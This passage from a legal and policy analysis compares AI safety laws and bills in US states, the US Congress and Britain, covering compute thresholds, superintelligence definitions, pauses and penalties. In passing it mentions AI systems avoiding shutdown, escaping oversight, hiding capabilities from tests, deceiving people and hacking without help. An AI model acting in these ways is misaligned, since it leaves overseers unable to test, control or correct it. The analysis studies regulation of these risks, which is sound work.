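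These objections show that an entity-based trigger would need a second trigger for unusually capable models from small developers. Compute alone would also miss those models, so the objections are not a good reason to prefer it. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since its revenue test and governance rules concern the company. Its whistleblower protections go further and cover danger from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including one below 10^26 operations, but the duty to follow a safety framework applies only to models above that threshold.

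### The example system falls below the line

The example system's developer has revenue of $2 billion a year, well above the revenue threshold. But it trained the system with 8 × 10^25 operations, 80% of the compute threshold, so the system is not a frontier model. Unless the developer has trained or begun training a model above that threshold, it is not a frontier developer either, and none of the duties in the three laws applies. The laws would then allow it to release the system, which can break into computers without help, after three months of unreported internal use. The system's training compute is eight times the EU threshold.

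The firm could easily cross the threshold later. If it decided to give the system a memory and planned another 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and the firm would become a large frontier developer when that training began. It would then have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a system's hacking ability could cause a catastrophe, even though that ability would be the same as the week before. The firm could instead limit the additional training to 1.9 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold.

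Even above the threshold, these laws would not stop the firm from releasing the system. A first violation in any of the three states could cost it at most $1 million, which it earns in under four and a half hours. The EU could fine it up to $60 million. The state fines are too small to change the plans of a firm this size, so the laws depend on publicity, whistleblowers and the risk of penalties for repeated violations.

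An entity-based law might already cover the firm. If the law applied to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development, the firm would qualify by spending half its revenue on that work. The law would not cover a rival that built an identical system for a tenth of the money.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

The White House and some members of Congress want a single national rule, but the main attempts to override state AI laws so far have not been statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. In July, the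 Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author plans to reintroduce it.

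Congress can pre-empt state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, gives way where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what happens before deployment, including training and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate what happens after deployment.

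California would probably lose its power to enforce most of the framework duty, at least for models still in development. Its rules on internal use might survive because of a drafting slip. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but the section on state laws doesn't mention a third party. A state could therefore argue that a company deploys a model when it lets its own staff use it.

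In return, the draft would impose federal duties that are stricter in several ways. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, which would surely have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Licensed auditors would judge whether a company's framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. But the audit section would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

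Three years is a long time for a freeze to stop states from adapting. If efficiency triples each year, a result that took 10^26 operations at the start of the freeze would take about 3.7 × 10^24 at the end. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. All three state laws cover transparency and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would reverse much of the bill's effect by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Somebody would then have to decide what "more protective" means.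 For example, a state law with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and no audit requirement would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits than a federal law with a 15-day deadline and an audit requirement.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues for one national standard. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he warned that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses. This is a fair worry about AI law in general but a weak argument against these three laws. They share their definitions, and they will never apply to a business that cannot spend about $100 million on a training run. A company that complies with the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three.

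The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, any of which could copy the Illinois law, including its threshold.

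## Two bills in the US Congress that define superintelligence

The state laws do not use the word "superintelligence", but two bills in the US Congress define it. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025). It would have the government test advanced AI and advise Congress about superintelligence. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which people who build superintelligence could go to prison.

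### Testing and advice under S. 2938

S. 2938 would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to take part as soon as it took steps to start training such a system, and hand over code, training data or model weights if the Secretary asked for them. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The example system's owner has $2 billion in revenue, so a year of refusal would cost it at least 18% of that.

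Taking part in the tests would be the only condition for release. The Secretary could not block a system that did badly in them, even one that had tried to disable its own off switch. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and could then sell the system.

The term "superintelligence" appears only in the bill's definitions and in the advice the programme must give. The tests must help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent. If superintelligence seems likely, the programme must also develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The Secretary would send Congress a first plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

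To count as superintelligence under S. 2938, an AI must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

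The second characteristic alone describes human-level AI. S. 2938 therefore uses "superintelligence" for something closer to AGI that works alone and might rewrite itself. Bostrom's definition requires far more ability, but Good's loop could start well before a system met that definition, so the lower standard suits a programme meant to give early warning. The hedges in the third characteristic lower the standard further, because anyone denying that a system qualified would have to show that its escape was implausible.

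This looseness does little harm in S. 2938. If officials wrongly decide that a system is close to superintelligence, Congress receives a mistaken report, but no one faces prison as a result.

S. 2938 defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", wording that the OECD used in 2019 and dropped in 2023. A lawyer could argue that a system that had begun to set its own goals was no longer AI under the bill, although the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes systems that pursue unintended goals. A court would probably answer that a person had defined the system's original objective. The wording could matter more if another legislature copied it.

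### The ban, the pause and the penalties

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

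Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above a threshold of 10^25 operations, or deploy one that was not yet public, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. After that, a developer would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute such a system and its approval to deploy it, according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

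The ban on superintelligence is permanent and separate from the pause. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, says the ban covers owning and funding superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, so investors would also need to consider what a laboratory was building.

Company decision-makers, and people unconnected to a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. In US criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Employees who aren't decision-makers could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcibly dissolving the company and cancelling its charter.

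The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the main federal nuclear weapons crimes require a knowing or wilful act, and recklessness is easier to prove.

| | S. 2938 | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Changes to the threshold | The Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve | The new department's secretary adjusts it every year |
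| Condition for release | Taking part in federal testing | Federal approval |
| Role of superintelligence | A subject of tests and advice | A permanent ban |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

### From "match" to "exceeds"

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The table compares S. 2938 with the 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), and with the sponsors' 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

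| Text | Comparison with humans | Range | What else counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | "match or exceed" | "most domains or tasks" | Autonomy and potential self-modification are also required |
| Summary of 3 September | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | The ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| Release of 23 September | "exceeds" | "most domains" | The ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |

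The Standard and HK01 both describe the introduced bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields, so it probably uses the stricter wording.

The earlier wording would have extended the ban on superintelligence to human-level AI, because AI that can "match" humans is human-level. It might even have covered systems that most definitions place below human level, since ten occupations out of a hundred could be a "broad range". Sanders told the Associated Press that he was worried about a superintelligence "smarter than human beings" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and "exceeds" describes that better than "match" does.

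The difference in wording could decide whether the example system's developers had committed a crime. The system matches the median professional on 80% of the desk tasks its owner tested, so it probably meets the 3 September wording. It probably does not meet the 23 September wording, because it does not exceed professionals. The later release also dropped "or tasks". The system reaches human level at most desk work, but it earns full marks in only three of the ten domains that make up the AGI Score.

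But neither version specifies which humans to compare a system with. The example system might well exceed humans in most domains if a prosecutor compared it with randomly chosen adults instead of professionals. A system slightly better than the average person in just over half of all domains would meet even the stricter wording, although hardly any researchers would call it superintelligent. Congress could exclude such a system by requiring a comparison with the best human experts.

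GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, the day the summary came out, and it would plausibly have met the summary's definition of superintelligence. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra exceeds people in most domains. OpenAI's best evidence against that might be Marcus's estimate that Astra met one or two of his ten criteria for AGI.

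Even if the example system and Astra do not exceed people, they could still count as superintelligence if they could disempower humanity. Nobody can test that directly. A court would have to infer it from other abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and from how much access the system would have to weapons, money and computers. The summary of 3 September included "undermining" the US government as well as overthrowing it, which might have covered a system that produces very effective propaganda. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

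The example system is arguably superintelligent under S. 2938, though it falls far short of Good's and Bostrom's definitions. It matches people on most of the tasks tested, and because it does AI research and breaks into computers, it could plausibly change itself and escape oversight. It forgets everything between tasks, so it does not work on its own for long stretches, but giving it a file for notes might be an easy modification that fixes this. Its owner would still have no duties, because it trained the system with only 80% of the compute that brings a developer into the programme, and the Energy Department's search for superintelligence would therefore exclude the system.

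OpenAI, by contrast, would probably have to enter Astra in the programme. If its 100,000 or more chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would pass the pause's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and S. 2938's threshold in about 29 days.

### The ban on dangerous abilities

The Sanders and Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a phrase that Casar highlighted, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics are specific abilities, so a prosecutor would not have to compare the system with people across most domains. Press accounts list avoiding shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and recursive self-improvement.

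This part of the bill addresses the complaint that a ban triggered by superintelligence would come too late if AI improved itself quickly. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which he considers critical (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

The example system would probably be illegal because it breaks into computers without help. None of the laws in force bans it for that. Its owner could argue that "unauthorised" describes an attack, not an ability, and that the system attacks only computers whose owners have agreed to a test. But the sponsors write about removing "dangerous capabilities", which suggests that the ability itself matters. Astra has the same problem, since OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyberattack.

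Some of the other abilities could cover almost every advanced model. Most chatbots can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and an AI agent that edits its own instruction file has, in a small way, modified its own functions. If the department read the list that broadly, the precursor ban would prohibit much of what companies sell today. Setting a high minimum for each ability would require capability thresholds like those companies now write for themselves.

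The pause would also make these abilities harder to remove. Developers usually make a model less able or less willing to hack by training it further, but nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was ready. Unless Congress added an exception for safety work, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability during the pause could switch the model off but not fix it.

### What a developer can know before training

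A developer can calculate its training compute months in advance, so it would know whether the pause or S. 2938's testing duty applied to it, but it can only forecast whether its next model will exceed people in most domains. For example, a firm might forecast from its earlier models that a new one will exceed people in 45% of domains. If the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the model has about a 16% chance of passing 50%.

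A one-in-six chance is a substantial risk if the result is a system that nobody may legally possess. The firm's executives would have known about the risk because their own staff had calculated it, so a prosecutor could argue that the training run was reckless. A firm that made no forecast could more plausibly claim that it had not consciously ignored a risk, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to make forecasts.

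Training in stages would reduce the problem. The firm could stop after each tenth of the run, test the unfinished model and continue only if it was still well below the line. This works if abilities improve gradually and the tests reveal them. The tests may not reveal them if the model hides its capabilities, which S. 2938 lists as one form of "scheming behavior".

Licensing offers the developer more protection. The developer would submit a plan before development, and the department would decide whether to allow it. The department would be no better than the developer at predicting a system's abilities, but it could impose conditions, such as a test at every stage. A developer that met them would have strong evidence that it had not been reckless. Developers would not have this protection during the pause, but they also could not legally start a large training run.

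More efficient training would also weaken the pause. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could reproduce the example system with about 8.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The secretary could lower the threshold, but only after the post was filled. Until then, only the ban on dangerous abilities could block such a system, and the government would have few ways to detect violations.

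### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar base their case mainly on what AI companies have done and said. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that AI escaped their control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make the technology more powerful if they admit they do not fully understand it. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

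The sponsors also cite earlier promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause or halt development if their systems became too dangerous for the available safeguards. They say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, which slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. But OpenAI chose when to slow down and for how long, which supports the sponsors' broader point. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

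Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but spoke only for himself, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. These people know the technology and would presumably lose income if the bill passed, though their endorsements don't show that the danger is real.

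Other AI safety advocates are less convinced. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Whether the crime is too vague

The US Constitution does not allow criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid or that police and prosecutors can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court added that judging whether a person's actual conduct posed a "substantial risk" was normally acceptable.

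By that reasoning, the ability to disempower humanity is the weakest part of the bill's definition, because a court would have to imagine how a catastrophe might happen and guess whether the system could cause it. A comparison with human performance is less vulnerable, because experts can test the system itself. But they would still have to choose which humans to compare it with and in which domains, and defendants would argue that they could not have known which choices a jury would accept.

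Supporters can reply that criminal law often depends on matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though businesspeople had to estimate which restraints on trade were unreasonable. The developers of systems above 10^25 operations are also wealthy companies with lawyers, and the bill would punish only people who were at least reckless.

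The recklessness requirement only partly makes up for the vague definition. It protects an engineer who had no idea that a model might be superintelligent, but an engineer who has all the test results could still be unsure whether it is. Prosecutors would face the same uncertainty, since they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt a point on which Forrester and Marcus disagree after looking at the same model. In practice, the vague definition might let guilty people avoid conviction more often than it led to innocent people being convicted.

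Congress could avoid most of this problem by attaching the prison terms to more clearly defined acts, such as training above the compute threshold without authorisation or ignoring an order to shut a system down. The bill already contains the licensing rules this would require. The department could then use the broad definition of superintelligence to decide which plans to refuse, and a company could challenge a refusal in court before anybody risked prison.

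### China and other countries

A ban in the United States would not stop developers elsewhere. Opponents of sweeping restrictions argue that China would continue while American companies stopped. President Trump has told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

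Sanders replies that the United States and China must cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls to prevent them from developing superintelligence. But Reagan gave up American intermediate-range missiles only under a 1987 treaty that bound both sides and let each inspect the other, whereas the pause in this bill would begin whether or not China agreed to anything.

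The sponsors' own description of the danger supports a better reply. A country gains from building superintelligence first only if it can control the result. If nobody can control it, the risk that China will cause a catastrophe is no reason for Americans to cause one sooner. The objection therefore depends on how likely the winner of the race is to stay in control. The more likely people think that is, the more they will see the ban as surrender.

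Even by the sponsors' reasoning, the pause has drawbacks that the permanent ban does not. It would stop models that people can still control, including those that could help defend against foreign hackers, and it might shrink the American lead during negotiations.

### The benefits a ban would lose

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness*, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

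Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI systems. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at one task but does not exceed people in most domains. People could also keep using today's chatbots in many cases, since the bill would not automatically prohibit every one.

Castro was responding to the 3 September announcement, when the definition still included "match", and his objection is much stronger against that version. A model as good as a competent chemist, programmer and statistician could do much useful research without outperforming anyone. The later wording would be more likely to allow such a model if it had none of the forbidden abilities. That condition may be hard to meet in biology, because the knowledge needed to design a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to design a virus.

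The pause might do more harm than the ban in the short term. Few government departments are "fully staffed", and one that had to hire AI experts from the companies it regulated might take years to fill its posts. A hostile president could make the pause last indefinitely by leaving posts empty. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would limit that harm, and S. 2938 has one for its testing programme.

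### A law that already names AGI

Congress has already addressed AGI in one law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI and planning how the department should adopt and oversee more advanced AI.

The act places no duty on AI developers, and nothing happens to a company if the committee decides that AGI is near. Like S. 2938, it uses the milestone to direct the government's attention. The committee can therefore do useful work without settling whether a model such as Astra is AGI.

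### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November 2026. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called on Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda from the first day. Both versions of the bill were still in committee (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

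All these bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Senate referred S. 2938 to committee in September 2025 and had taken no further action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

The Democratic majorities will make hearings on a ban more likely, but a ban is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Opponents in the Senate could also require 60 votes to bring the bill to a final vote. Not all Democrats are committed to a ban, which has been proposed mainly by the party's progressive wing.

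*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a priority for the party's potential presidential candidates, and Sanders wants candidates to start talking about it now. For now, a testing programme like the one in S. 2938 has better prospects. That bill has sponsors from both parties, and ten House members, also from both parties, urged their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump could veto a testing programme too, but it is a milder measure than a ban, since companies would have to take the tests but could release their systems whatever the results.

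## The British bill that defines superintelligence by its power over the state

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The ban would cover any AI system that could seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The two American bills rely mainly on comparing AI with people across most domains, which Sobel's bill does not do.

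The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The quotations and clauses below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that was circulating by May 2026. The September text, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, has the same definition of superintelligence except that "capabilities" became "capability". This makes no legal difference, because the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes. Other clauses may have changed more.

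### Overcoming the state

The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the four authorities.

ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, gives a likely reason for this approach in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could overpower governments and their security institutions. Sobel similarly told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If that is the danger, whether a system writes contracts as well as a median solicitor matters little, and a system that outperformed every living mathematician might threaten nobody.

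The definition also avoids the argument over which humans to compare a system with. However, a court can't directly test whether a system could defeat the army, so it would have to infer this from other evidence, as it would under the American bill's clause on disempowering humanity.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent would also depend on how well the state defends itself. If the police lost half their computer specialists, a system they could previously have stopped might become legally superintelligent even though nobody had changed it. Better defences could remove the same system from the ban.

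"Circumvent" sets a much lower standard than "displace". Criminal gangs already circumvent the police when they lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. An AI tool that could do this to many hospitals at once might count as superintelligent, even if it followed a criminal's instructions at every step, because the definition does not require autonomy. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. A prosecutor would argue that one is enough, and the list can be read that way, but that reading would extend the ban on superintelligence to some fairly ordinary cyberweapons. The ban binds the Crown, so the British state could not build them either.

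### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of the draft concerns "precursors", which are things that bring superintelligence closer. There are three kinds, each with its own rule.

| Precursor | What ministers must list | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Designated suppliers keep records of their customers |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
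| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | A ban |

The draft requires designated suppliers, such as large cloud companies, to record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. It sets no threshold for training compute. Any supplier must also tell the government if it suspects that a customer is using its chips to commit an offence under the act, much as banks must report suspected money laundering. The government could therefore learn about a large training run even if the developer did not report it.

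A system has a precursor skill only if it can use the skill "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction. Under the draft, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count as meaningful direction. A chatbot that explains a hacking technique to a programmer would not qualify, but the example system would, because it breaks into computers without help.

Some of the skills are defined very broadly. High-risk technology includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. A program that designs cars by itself might therefore have a precursor skill. An agent that earns enough from an online shop to pay for its own servers might have one too. Manipulation is defined more narrowly. It covers persuading people to commit seriously harmful acts, but not persuading them to express opinions that the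 European Convention on Human Rights protects.

### The two main offences

A person commits the first offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. The draft includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A security firm that trains a model to find holes in its clients' networks could therefore commit the same crime as somebody trying to build a superintelligence, even if its staff think superintelligence is impossible. It would be no defence that they meant to benefit people or followed a voluntary safety code.

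The second offence is reckless disregard. The prosecution must first show a substantial risk that the work could produce superintelligence or help somebody produce it. It must then show that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

For the first step, the draft requires a court to presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. For the second, a developer's breach of the government's rules on precautions proves reckless disregard if the breach is connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

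The usual English test for recklessness is harder for prosecutors to meet. In *R v G* (2003), a criminal damage case, the House of Lords held that a defendant is reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a firm might protect itself by never forecasting what its models will be able to do. The British draft removes that incentive, because failing to consider the risk can itself be part of the offence. The drawback is that people who were merely careless could go to prison.

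Much then depends on what counts as a "material" improvement. The draft leaves this to the judgement of an expert in AI evaluation, who must consider the gain "meaningful". Suppose that a new version of a model succeeds in 26% of hacking tests and the old version succeeded in 20%. If the testers ran $n$ tests on each, the standard error of the six-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{n} + \frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{n}}$$

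which is 5.9 points for 100 tests and 1.9 points for 1,000. With 100 tests, the gain could easily be luck. With 1,000 it is almost certainly real, but the expert would still have to decide whether a real gain of six points is meaningful.

It is also unclear what the expert should compare the new model with. If the comparison is with the same model before training, when its settings are random and it cannot hack at all, nearly every model that learns to program has improved materially, including one far behind products already on sale. If the comparison is with the developer's previous model, a firm could release ten versions, each only 3% better than the last, and end up with one 34% better than the model it started from.

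The penalties are harsher than those in any of the other laws and bills. An individual could go to prison for life for either offence or for pursuing a banned accelerant. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. The court would also have to confiscate relevant model weights, data and hardware and have them destroyed, unless they were needed for evidence or an investigation.

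### The example system in Britain

The example system is probably not superintelligent under the draft. It forgets everything between tasks, so it would struggle to run a long campaign against the army or the intelligence services. It could still qualify, because one successful attack on the power grid might be serious enough, and "circumvent" is a low standard.

The work that produced the system's hacking skill is a bigger problem for the firm. If the firm deliberately trained the system to hack, it could be guilty of the intentional offence. If the skill was a by-product of teaching the system to program, the court would presume a substantial risk, and the outcome would depend on how carefully the firm had acted. The fine could reach $200 million, more than three times the EU maximum, plus about $274,000 for each further day. The three months of internal use would not protect the firm,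 because the offences concern development rather than release.

All this assumes that the firm did a substantial part of the work in Britain. If it did everything in California, it committed no offence. It could also sell the system in Britain, since the draft bans the deployment of superintelligence only. A British company could therefore face prosecution for building a system that its customers may lawfully buy from an American one. If the researchers were in London and the chips in Texas, the organisational work in London might be enough for the law to apply to the firm.

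### AI research under human direction

The firm also uses the system for AI research, and the draft makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research. Research counts as automated only if AI systems do a substantial part of it with "material autonomy". This requires that the AI determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

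The example system does well-defined research under human direction. It probably influences the methods, since a useful research assistant suggests experiments. But if a person approves each stage in advance, the system lacks material autonomy and the firm complies with the law.

That approval could become a formality. If the system proposed 400 experiments a week, a supervisor could approve them all in three hours and twenty minutes by spending 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to understand them. Perfunctory human involvement does not count when a court decides whether an AI has a precursor skill, but the definition of material autonomy has no such exclusion. Parliament could fix this by adding the same wording to that definition.

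The draft bans working towards automated research as well as achieving it. If the firm recorded its supervised experiments to train a successor that could work alone, it would probably commit an offence even though a person had approved every experiment. The work that Anthropic's Claude "leads" would raise a similar question if the company did it in Britain. The answer could matter a great deal to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

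### Acting early

The main advantage of regulating precursors is that the rules apply early, since the ban on automated research covers the first step of Good's loop. The rules on skills also cover hacking, which the AGI Score does not measure.

The bill would also let inspectors test a system without its developer watching, and stop the developer from keeping the results. That would make it harder for a company to train a model to do badly on the government's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute currently evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis, according to a commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank.

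Acting early also catches many systems that would never have become dangerous. Programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, so training a model to program better will often make it a better hacker. ControlAI anticipated this overlap, and under its draft, ministers must require precautions for abilities that may indirectly improve a precursor skill. But programming is one of the main uses of advanced AI, and a developer can't remove everything useful to hackers from its training data without also removing much of what programmers need. Taken literally, the draft could stop most frontier development in Britain, although Miotti insists that AI in general is vital for defence, science and the economy.

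The rules on precautions could soften this, because they must be proportionate to the risk. Ministers would write them, and would have to explain to Parliament which threats each precaution addresses and why it goes no further than necessary, then review that explanation at least every six months. This procedure is more demanding than for most delegated powers, but the rules would still take effect unless Parliament voted against them, whereas adding a new skill or accelerant would need Parliament's approval.

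The Home Secretary would hold these powers, and the law's effect would depend heavily on how quickly the Home Office used them. The act would come into force three months after becoming law, but a skill counts as a precursor only once ministers have listed it, and the draft sets no deadline for the list. Ministers would have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and for developers who report their own accidents, so for up to three months an engineer could commit an offence by accident and have no protected way to report it.

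The draft's penalties are also oddly arranged. The Home Secretary could use an emergency direction to order a company to stop an activity, even if the company had broken no law. Ignoring that order carries at most two years in prison, while carelessly improving a model's hacking skill can carry a life sentence. The heavier penalty would make more sense for ignoring the order, because a developer knows whether it has received one but can dispute whether an improvement was "material".

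### The kill switch amendment

Sobel had already tried to put superintelligence into British law through a narrower measure. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that in March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed a ControlAI-backed amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let the government shut down an AI system or a whole data centre that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

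The amendment's own definition, as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is stricter than the later bill's definition because it requires autonomy and joins its three conditions with "and". An AI tool that attacked hospitals on a criminal's orders would probably not meet it.

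The bill also relied less on its definition. The shutdown power would apply to any catastrophic risk, including people using ordinary AI for cyberattacks, so a minister could act without deciding whether a system was superintelligent. A mistaken shutdown might cost a data centre some business but would not send anyone to prison.

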